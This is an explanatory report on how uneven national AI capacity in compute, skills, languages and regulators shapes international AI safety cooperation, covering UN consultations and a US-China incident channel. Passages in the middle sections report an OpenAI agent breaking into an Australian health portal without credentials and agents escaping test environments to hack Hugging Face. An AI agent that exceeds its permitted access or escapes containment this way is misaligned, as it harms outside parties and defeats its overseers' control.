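# How uneven global AI capacity affects international cooperation on AI safety

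## What is unequal about AI capacity, and between whom?

AI capacity is a country's ability to build, run, test and regulate artificial intelligence. It depends on compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), skilled people, data, money, and public institutions that understand the technology. A few countries have a great deal of all these, and most have very little. Since 2023, governments have been trying to agree on ways to reduce serious harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The governments in these talks differ enormously in what they can build, inspect or enforce.

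The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, found that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States, 15% is in China, and the remaining 10% is spread across all other countries. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, assesses the evidence on AI for governments without recommending policy. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report in 2027.

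Discussions of the gap usually contrast the Global North, the high-income industrial countries, with the Global South. The latter is a loose political grouping of lower- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and whether it includes China is disputed. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer the label "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania with a history of economic marginalisation and racial subordination, but they treat China as an exception.

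### Compute

The panel took its compute shares for March 2025 from Pilz and colleagues. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts large AI clusters by the country they are located in, which may not be where their users or owners are. A firm in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia through a cloud service, and some owners have their headquarters abroad. The data on China are also less certain. They show China's share rising from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 and then falling, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether the peak was real or the result of thin coverage.

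The age of the panel's data is probably the bigger problem. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3 times a year. At that pace, the total grew roughly eightfold between March 2025 and December 2026, so the panel's shares describe only a small part of the compute now running.

Other ways of counting change the numbers more than the ranking. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, using Epoch AI's records of chip ownership but measuring electrical power instead of computing output. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks data-centre capacity more broadly. It projects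 56 gigawatts for the United States by the end of 2026 and puts China at over 24, the rest of Asia and the Pacific at about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 14, and Latin America at about 2. On that measure the American share is about half. But a gigawatt of ordinary servers does far less AI work than a gigawatt of advanced chips, so the 75% figure is probably a better guide to capacity for training frontier models.

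Very little of this hardware is in the poorer regions. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a finding by University of Oxford researchers that only 32 countries host data centres fit for advanced AI. Africa and Latin America have more than a quarter of the world's people but only 3% of its AI compute, according to *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings.

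### Models, people and languages

Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those everywhere else produced 13. The United Nations panel took the count from Stanford University's AI Index, and companies accounted for 91% of the total. The count probably makes the rest of the world look stronger than it is, because it gives a specialised system the same weight as a frontier model. The panel found that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Those companies also make many of the decisions that a safety agreement would try to influence, such as what safeguards a model has and when it is ready for release.

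Good figures on skilled people are harder to find. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. It reflects the pull of places that already have the companies and salaries, above all the United States, but it is three years old and covers only an elite. Brookings reports that only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 across 15 African countries have basic computer skills, which limits the pool of possible future engineers and regulators. Neither figure shows how many people can test a model or draft a workable regulation, the skills that matter most for safety rules.

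Language is a separate gap because models learn from text. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise their models for a small fraction of them. The panel reproduced a map that scores each country by how many AI datasets and models exist for its best-served native language on Hugging Face, a public repository. Scores range from 0.02 to 0.89. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 of the neglected languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion, so investment could close part of this gap fairly directly.

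Machine translation errors can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The United Nations panel also notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A safeguard that works in English tests may therefore fail for speakers of those languages, and the people best placed to notice will often live in countries with no testing body.

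### The state's ability to test and regulate

In 2025, the UN's trade and development agency found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were absent from the major discussions of AI governance. It also found that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Both figures measure formal participation and written policy, and the first is now dated, because in July 2026 the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Countries that took part may still lack engineers in their ministries.

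The International Monetary Fund tries to measure something closer to competence by scoring countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics. In the averages that Brookings cites, advanced economies score 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The order is believable, but the exact scores are less reliable. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven leading AI-readiness indexes in which the average correlation between them was only 33 to 47%. One problem is that a single national score hides the gap between a capital city and the countryside. The paper's fieldwork in Jordan also suggests that households may not know whom to complain to about a smart camera even when the country has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy.

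None of these indexes measures whether a government can examine a frontier model. The United Nations panel gave no count either, but it judged that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to do so. Expertise alone is not enough, because government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods of looking for hidden dangerous behaviour also require access to a model's internal workings, which the makers of closed models control.

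### Where the line between North and South fails

In both compute and number of models, the sharpest divide separates the United States and China from all other countries. Canada, Italy and Japan are far richer than Kenya, but all four depend largely on frontier models built by foreign companies. The richer countries depend on them from a stronger position because they have better-funded regulators and universities and more money to buy access. Some rich countries can also have leverage over AI without having a frontier developer, because they control a part of the supply chain that nobody can easily replace. ASML, a Dutch company, has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC of Taiwan similarly dominates leading-edge chip production.

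China is the hardest country to classify because its companies lead in open-weight models, but it trails the United States by a wide margin in compute. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking releases from Chinese companies.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, tried to measure that margin at a single site, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to examine the type, size and number of cooling units on the buildings, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and so how much computing equipment the buildings could run. They inferred which chips were probably inside from Huawei's chip sales over time.

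Researchers estimated that the Horinger data centre in China has capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the interval would be about an eighth. Among the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, they thought only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

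China spreading its chips more thinly is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two sites, because Huawei also produces far less compute than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each does less. US export controls are a large part of the reason. The gap at Horinger will not close soon, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

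The Global South is at least as uneven. India's government pays for a shared pool of about 18,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, and subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI, and the United Arab Emirates has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. In low-income countries, only 27% of people use the internet, according to Okolo and Raji. A policy that suits Saudi Arabia, such as permission to buy more advanced chips, does little for a government whose first problem is electricity or connectivity.

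India, at the upper end of the South in AI capacity, has many engineers, a large domestic market and a working public programme, but far less hardware than the leading American companies. If each processor in its pool matched an H100, the pool would have less than a quarter of Horinger's computing power and under 2% of Colossus 2's.

### Access and capacity

Using AI takes far fewer resources than building or evaluating it, so the gap in use is smaller. According to a Microsoft report that Brookings cites, 24.7% of the working-age population in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, a ratio of less than two to one. Cheaper subscriptions could equalise use without narrowing the much larger gap in compute.

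The United Nations panel draws the same distinction. A country that gets its models and cloud services from abroad can use a great deal of AI and still have little say over the standards and safeguards built into it, or over how well it suits local needs. For example, if a health ministry uses an American chatbot online, its doctors have access to a strong model, but the company decides how the model handles questions in the local language, when to change it and whether to keep offering it.

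With an open-weight model, the ministry can keep patients' data in the country, adapt the model to local practice and keep running it whatever the developer decides. It still needs hardware and people who can adapt the model. It also takes on a risk that the company used to manage, because anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can also weaken its safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop this. Downloading a model therefore increases a country's independence more than its ability to tell whether the model is safe.

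Some participants in AI diplomacy already treat the gap in AI capacity as an obstacle to agreement. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group with leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, says that differences in development, governance capacity and priorities have impeded international cooperation. The preface mentions this as background and does not distinguish between the ways it might happen. Such differences could impede cooperation in at least three ways, which need different evidence.

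Unequal AI capacity can affect a government's willingness to join a safety regime, its ability to comply, and its ability to check whether companies and other governments are complying. A safety regime is a set of international rules, standards and bodies, binding or voluntary, for reducing serious harm from AI. A government that expects few of AI's benefits and had no part in writing the rules may see little reason to join. Another may sign in good faith but lack the laws, staff or laboratories to do what it promised. A rich country with no frontier developer may be willing to join and able to comply, but still have to rely on a foreign company's account of what its newest model can do. A low-income country with no large data centres might find many of the rules easy to follow but stay out because it sees no benefit in joining.

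## Does AI safety need the countries that cannot build frontier models?

How much an AI safety agreement needs countries that cannot build frontier models depends on the danger it addresses. A government with nowhere to train a frontier model changes nothing by promising not to train one. But its participation may matter in an agreement on cyberattacks, because it may run health databases that a foreign company's AI agent can break into. Economists have worked out when a shared problem needs everyone's effort and when a few participants are enough, and their categories fit AI reasonably well.

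### Best shots, sums and weakest links

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. This is a weakest-link problem, because the sea comes in over the lowest wall and everyone's safety depends on whoever built it. His opposite case, a best-shot problem, was a city ringed by missile batteries that all fire at one incoming missile. A single hit saves everyone, so only the best shot counts. In the more familiar summation problem, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, every contribution adds to the total no matter who makes it.

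Suppose three countries put 9, 6 and 1 units of effort into reducing a shared danger. Their protection equals the largest effort in a best-shot problem (9), the total in a summation problem (16) and the smallest in a weakest-link problem (1). If the strongest country adds three units at home, these figures become 12, 19 and 1. If it pays for three units in the weakest country instead, they become 9, 19 and 4. A rich country that wants to be safer should therefore spend at home on best-shot problems and abroad on weakest-link ones.

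Hirshleifer also found that free riding is less of a problem when everyone's protection depends on the weakest link, because anyone who slacks lowers their own protection too. The bigger obstacle is being unable to contribute, since a citizen who cannot afford a higher wall leaves a gap even if they want to close it.

Scott Barrett applied these ideas to international agreements in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Barrett also added mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and only the countries able to do it have anything to give up.

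### Which AI tasks need whom?

Five AI safety tasks sort roughly as follows.

| Task | Closest type | Whose conduct decides the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint in frontier training | Mutual restraint | Companies and governments with enough compute |
| Securing model weights | Weakest link | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Siting of data centres | Between weakest link and summation | Countries with the electricity and chips to host them |
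| Misuse of released models | Weakest link at release, mostly summation afterwards | Developers first, then authorities everywhere |
| Incident reporting | Summation | Developers, and victims in any country |

Restraint in training frontier models also depends on every developer, since one reckless developer could undo everyone else's caution. But it requires cooperation only from the few companies that can train such models.

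A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, its trained parameters. If a foreign company keeps a copy in a data centre in a country with no frontier developer, the model's security depends partly on that country. The exporting government can address part of this risk without a treaty by deciding where copies may go. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted such controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

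Data-centre siting is harder to classify. One permissive country would set the standard for the world if it could host every developer that wanted to escape the rules, but its power supply and chip imports limit how much it can host. Such a country could be a serious loophole if it has cheap energy and good relations with chip suppliers, but not if its grid is weak.

When developers release their models, the most careless one determines what everyone else can obtain. Once an open-weight model is out, police, laboratories and network operators in every country can each stop some of the misuse. Attackers can still look for places where nobody is watching, so protection depends partly on the least watchful country. Each incident report is useful even if other countries report nothing, because other developers and governments can learn from it about a failure they might be able to prevent.

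Research on how to test models or make them safer is closer to a best-shot public good, because one laboratory can solve a problem and publish the answer for everyone. Testing in neglected languages is an exception, because each language must be tested separately.

### The case for a small agreement

If the main danger comes from training frontier models, only a few countries need to sign an agreement. According to the United Nations panel's figures for 2025, two countries hosted 90% of the computing power of the largest known AI supercomputers. An agreement between them could cover most frontier training while leaving out more than 190 other countries. Two governments can also discuss matters that neither would raise in front of 193 delegations, such as the results of a secret test.

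Many of the states that join a wide agreement may lack the capabilities it restricts. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, describes this pattern in the long UN talks on autonomous weapons. The more capable states were of deploying such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. Even a treaty with 150 signatures could therefore constrain almost no states.

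The United States, which has the most compute, also does not want a universal regime. On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Countries that insist on universal membership before acting may therefore wait a long time for the United States to join.

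Two days later the United States completed a narrow deal with China. It began in May, when President Trump visited China and agreed with President Xi to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together. Economic officials from both sides then met in New York and discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two countries reached the agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

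The U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which match almost word for word. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council expected it "in" November.

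The same article's headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison fits the channel's purpose, but neither government promised to limit what it builds or to test anything. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

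On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the planned US-China incident channel to carry rapid warnings of serious incidents and the dialogue to cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks were still due, and public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

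The deal is good evidence that two rivals can agree on something narrow within a few months. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree to hold back a model, which would require each of them to give up far more than a phone line does. An agreement is also only as effective as each government's control over its companies, and Chesterman points out that the American government's pre-release scrutiny of frontier models was voluntary when the essay appeared.

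### The case for wide membership

Chesterman expects some companies to look for permissive jurisdictions if other countries tighten their rules, and considers the need for a global regime perhaps the strongest argument for including more countries. The essay compares AI with terrorism and cybersecurity, where bad actors can move or hide their location. Export controls on chips limit where developers can relocate, because the United States can refuse to supply countries with lax rules. The controls do less to stop someone from misusing a model they already have a copy of.

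Harm crosses borders even when nobody relocates. On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI in the United States used an internal model as an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

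OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was cautious on this point because the investigation was still running (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how late the warning came and how it was given.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message about a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. OpenAI therefore accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the delay, and the government of a well-funded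 state accounted for the rest.

Australia has a signals intelligence agency and a round-the-clock cyber security team, but it still learned from OpenAI, the company responsible, that an Australian health department website had been breached. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reports that the government was not confident it knew what OpenAI's agent had done until the company briefed its officials on 22 September. A government with fewer specialists would probably have taken longer to find and understand OpenAI's email about the breach.

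The Center on International Cooperation describes another breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, the model repository. The US-China channel would not have helped Australia, because it is bilateral and neither government promised to warn anyone else.

An American law requiring developers to warn foreign victims promptly would have brought most of the needed improvement in OpenAI's conduct, even if Australia had signed nothing. But somebody in the affected country would still have to read the warning, check it and repair the server, and investigators may need logs that only the victim holds. Australia responded by closing the portal and moving the data to more secure systems.

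Countries that are left out will also write their own rules. Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks in November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations call for officials to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but do not yet create a duty to report. If dozens of governments write separate rules, a company whose agent affects 30 countries at once could face 30 definitions of an incident. A common reporting form becomes more useful with every country that adopts it, so wide participation helps the AI powers too.

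The argument from legitimacy is harder to assess. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, 2025) introduces a report whose contributors, from eight Global South countries, argue that including the South strengthens the legitimacy of international agreements. Past agreements gave them grounds for complaint. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives. Interest has since spread, and 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. This shows that many governments care about AI, but not that they would ignore or obstruct a sensible agreement between the United States and China. Chesterman does offer one precedent for including many states from the start. Human rights norms grew partly from commitments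 that many states accepted because the initial requirements were modest.

The best argument for wide membership may be that more countries will become able to build powerful models. If world AI compute keeps growing about 3.3 times a year, a country that has a tenth of a leader's compute today and grows at that rate will reach the leader's present level in about two years. The leader will have more compute by then, but if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, anyone who reaches that level later can cause the same harm. Rules that bind only today's leaders would then cover less of the danger each year. This is a reason to include India and the Gulf states soon, but most low-income countries have so little compute that they would take much longer to reach that level.

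Small and universal agreements can also coexist. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China deal, and the UN's universal processes. The different tasks call for roughly this mix. The two AI powers could negotiate restraint in training, any agreement on model weights and data centre locations would need to include the few dozen countries that host advanced data centres, and incident reporting should be open to everyone.

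### When is joining worthwhile?

A government deciding whether to join an AI safety agreement should consider only what joining adds, because countries that stay out still get much of the benefit. If the United States and China prevent a disaster, Bolivia is safer whether or not it signed.

Let *b* be the addition to the country's own safety from joining, and *c* the cost of doing what the agreement requires. Let *t* be the transfer it receives as a member, in money, equipment or training, and *a* the value of access that outsiders lose, for example to models or early warnings. The country joins if

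*b* + *t* + *a* ≥ *c*

This is the participation constraint, which requires that a country gain at least as much by joining as by staying out. With the invented values *b* = 2, *c* = 5 and *a* = 0, joining without a transfer would leave the country 3 units worse off, so it would need *t* = 3. If membership also brought access worth 1, a transfer of 2 would be enough.

The existing members will pay the country 3 only if its joining is worth at least 3 to them. Suppose the country has large data centres that could shelter developers from the rules, and its membership is worth 8 to the others. Any transfer between 3 and 8 then leaves both sides at least as well off as before. If the country instead hosts no compute and its membership is worth only 1 to the others, no transfer can satisfy both sides, because joining would cost the country 5 and the total benefit to all countries, including itself,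 would be only 3. The members would then leave it out even if they had no prejudice against poor countries.

That result depends heavily on the cost of 5. A country with no large data centres can accept a duty to license large training runs at almost no cost, and if *c* falls to 1, it joins without any payment. The cost stays high when an agreement requires the same inspectors, laboratories and reports from every member. Ozone and climate agreements gave poorer members lighter or later duties, and a safety regime that did the same could include many countries that could not afford to join a uniform one.

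A country's membership may also become more valuable over time. Suppose it is worth 1 today but would be worth 8 if the country became a large host of data centres, and that the country's promise would still bind it then. Paying 3 now makes sense if the chance of this is at least two in seven, or about 29%, since 8 × 2/7 + 1 × 5/7 = 3. If the country could withdraw once its data centres were running, the members would get very little for their payment.

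The members may also fail to pay when they should. If the country's joining is worth 2 to the United States and 2 to China, the combined value of 4 exceeds the price of 3. But neither would pay the full price alone, and each would prefer that the other pay it.

The inequality leaves out several things that governments care about, including fairness. In the example of the large host, a transfer of exactly 3 leaves the country no better off, while the members gain 5. The constraint predicts that the country will accept, or at least be indifferent, but a real government might refuse such a lopsided bargain, especially if it thinks the members created the danger.

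Governments also care about status. Beijing values being named one of "two leading AI powers" apart from any warning the channel may carry. The same phrase reminds other governments that they are left out of the talks. A government may join a body that does little for its safety because it wants a say there, or reject rules it could easily follow because others wrote them.

Distrust lowers the value of whatever the members offer. A country that thinks it has only an even chance of receiving its transfer would need a promise of 6 to expect 3. It has some reason for doubt, because access policy can change with an election. In January 2025, the United States issued controls on model weights as part of a wider rule on AI exports. Chesterman records that the next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting controls on advanced chips.

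Domestic politics can also outweigh national gains and losses in a government's decisions. A ministry may want an agreement that a local industry opposes, or voters may suddenly demand action. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information in the breached Medicare portal "not particularly sensitive", but Information Age found that the breach had strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

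## What do governments with little AI capacity ask for?

Governments with little AI capacity mostly ask for help building it and for a say in the rules. Few of them oppose safety rules outright, and Pakistan has called for limits on frontier AI that the United States rejects.

### The Geneva consultations

The largest record of these requests comes from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. It cannot make binding rules. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The United States took part only at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

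Six months of consultations before the meeting produced more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and individuals. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (Davison, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The consultation form gives little reason to read this as a sign that governments care less about safety.

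The form asked respondents to choose up to four of seven themes as priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". This wording appears in the reply from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. The themes included safe and trustworthy AI, capacity-building, human rights and open-source software, so respondents could choose both safety and capacity-building.

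Suppose the UN ranked the themes by how many respondents picked each one. If 80 of 100 governments picked capacity-building and 75 picked safety, capacity-building would rank first, yet at least 55 governments would have picked both. If 80 of 100 civil society groups picked safety and 75 picked capacity-building, their ranking would be the reverse, although the two groups would differ by only five percentage points on each theme. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can learn little from which theme ranked first without knowing the counts.

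The question was also about what the respondent itself would work on, so a ministry with no engineers might consider AI very dangerous and still choose training as its priority.

"Governments" here includes rich ones as well as poor ones, because neither Davison nor Tanner and colleagues separate their answers. Even China told the Geneva meeting to focus on capacity-building. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, added that countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides (Yan, 2026, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*). That freedom would suit China, whose companies want foreign users for their models.

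The best regional evidence is in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), which reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. The high ranking for safety is therefore unlikely to be a purely Western result, though Asia includes rich countries such as Japan, and the regional mix may have differed between groups. When asked what would make the Dialogue a success, the Global South Alliance began with safety limits in its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026). It called for agreed "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that all countries would treat as unacceptable.

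### Capacity for what?

The capacity these countries want includes the ability to make AI safe. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel who heads a research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. The remarks appear in Wang and Chen's *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System* (2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua. A request for help with these tasks concerns both capacity and safety, but the form had separate boxes for the two and no way to record that a request combined them.

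Costa Rica made the most practical proposal of this kind. It wanted countries to agree before the next Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in many languages, and later to recognise one another's tests and audits. It also set a condition, recorded in the United Nations transcript, that every country should have "the capacity to help define the rules".

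Much of Costa Rica's list matches what leading AI figures asked of the Security Council in September, though the country has no frontier developer. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and for fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

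Most of the Geneva discussion was less specific. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, opened it with four priorities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The first was safety, and he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them. Capacity was third, and he called public spending on it in developing countries "a rounding error" compared with nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure.

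On 8 September the co-chairs published a summary in which they found emerging agreement in four areas. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists them as AI's promise for development, the persistent divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation. None of the four includes testing frontier models or losing control of them, even though safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's main themes. The co-chairs did stress that countries need capacity as well as access.

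The gap probably comes from the broad membership. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The Dialogue also has little time to narrow the gap, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Eight governments in September

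In September 2026, governments set out their positions on AI at the General Assembly's annual debate and the Security Council's AI briefing. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven countries other than China and the Western AI powers. The eight countries from the Global South differ widely in what they want.

| Country | What its representative asked for | Closest position |
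| --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, limited liability for companies that use AI agents, tax incentives | Opposition to safety rules |
| Nigeria | A future free of "paranoia", with AI used in health, schools and farming | Opposition to putting risk first |
| Pakistan | Human control and military restraint, without new barriers to access | Conditional support |
| India | The right of each nation to develop its own models | Conditional support |
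| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | A voice |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of its minerals at home | A voice |
| DR Congo | The UN Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building | A voice and resources |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Resources |

Pakistan made the most detailed case. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must keep control over AI and limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar also warned that a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace of frontier AI while restrictions held everyone else back. He called this danger "a new form of gatekeeping".

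The condition makes sense because a slowdown could narrow or widen the gap. If the leading companies trained new models more slowly and everyone else carried on, other countries could catch up somewhat. If the leaders enforced the slowdown by denying chips and models to everyone else, the gap would stay the same or grow. Pakistan could reasonably support the first kind of slowdown and oppose the second, even if both reduced the danger equally.

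In November Pakistan again asked the Security Council for guardrails on AI and said that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan has its own reason to worry about AI that shortens the time for military decisions, because both it and its neighbour India have nuclear weapons. Its complaint about exclusion also fits its diplomacy, since it is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed.

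India told the Security Council that AI needs standards that address risks and build trust, with benefits accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). Its September speech a year later stressed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem". The two statements are compatible if the standards leave countries free to build their own models, though the speech alone could be read as rejecting common rules. India would probably object to a rule that licensed only today's leaders to train frontier models.

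Nigeria's position is the hardest to classify. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, and he named no rule that Nigeria would reject. Nigeria seems to be objecting to how much emphasis is put on AI's dangers, and a government could object to that and still accept an agreement on incident reporting.

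Barbados and South Africa asked for influence but said little about how they would use it. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that AI will affect every state, so every state should help shape the rules. Egriselda López, the Dialogue's co-chair from El Salvador, heard the same wish in Geneva, where many member states were "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The AI powers give up less by granting a seat in the talks than by transferring technology, though governments that only want to be heard today may later use the seat to ask for money.

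### Does capacity explain the differences?

In the September statements, only one of the eight governments, Argentina, clearly rejected regulation in advance, and it is richer than most of the others. The statements do not show the pattern expected if a lack of AI capacity made governments oppose safety rules, with opposition common among countries with little capacity and rare among the AI powers.

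Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also raised an objection unrelated to capacity. He said that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". More chips and engineers would not resolve this objection, because it is about state power. Such help might still persuade Argentina to sign a text, but it probably wouldn't create much enthusiasm for enforcing it.

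The United States, which has by far the most compute, took a position closer to Argentina's than to Pakistan's. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also told the Security Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. At the same meeting, Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Shang and Tan's *Security Council Discusses AI Development and Safety Risks* (2026), another Chinese-language report for Xinhua.

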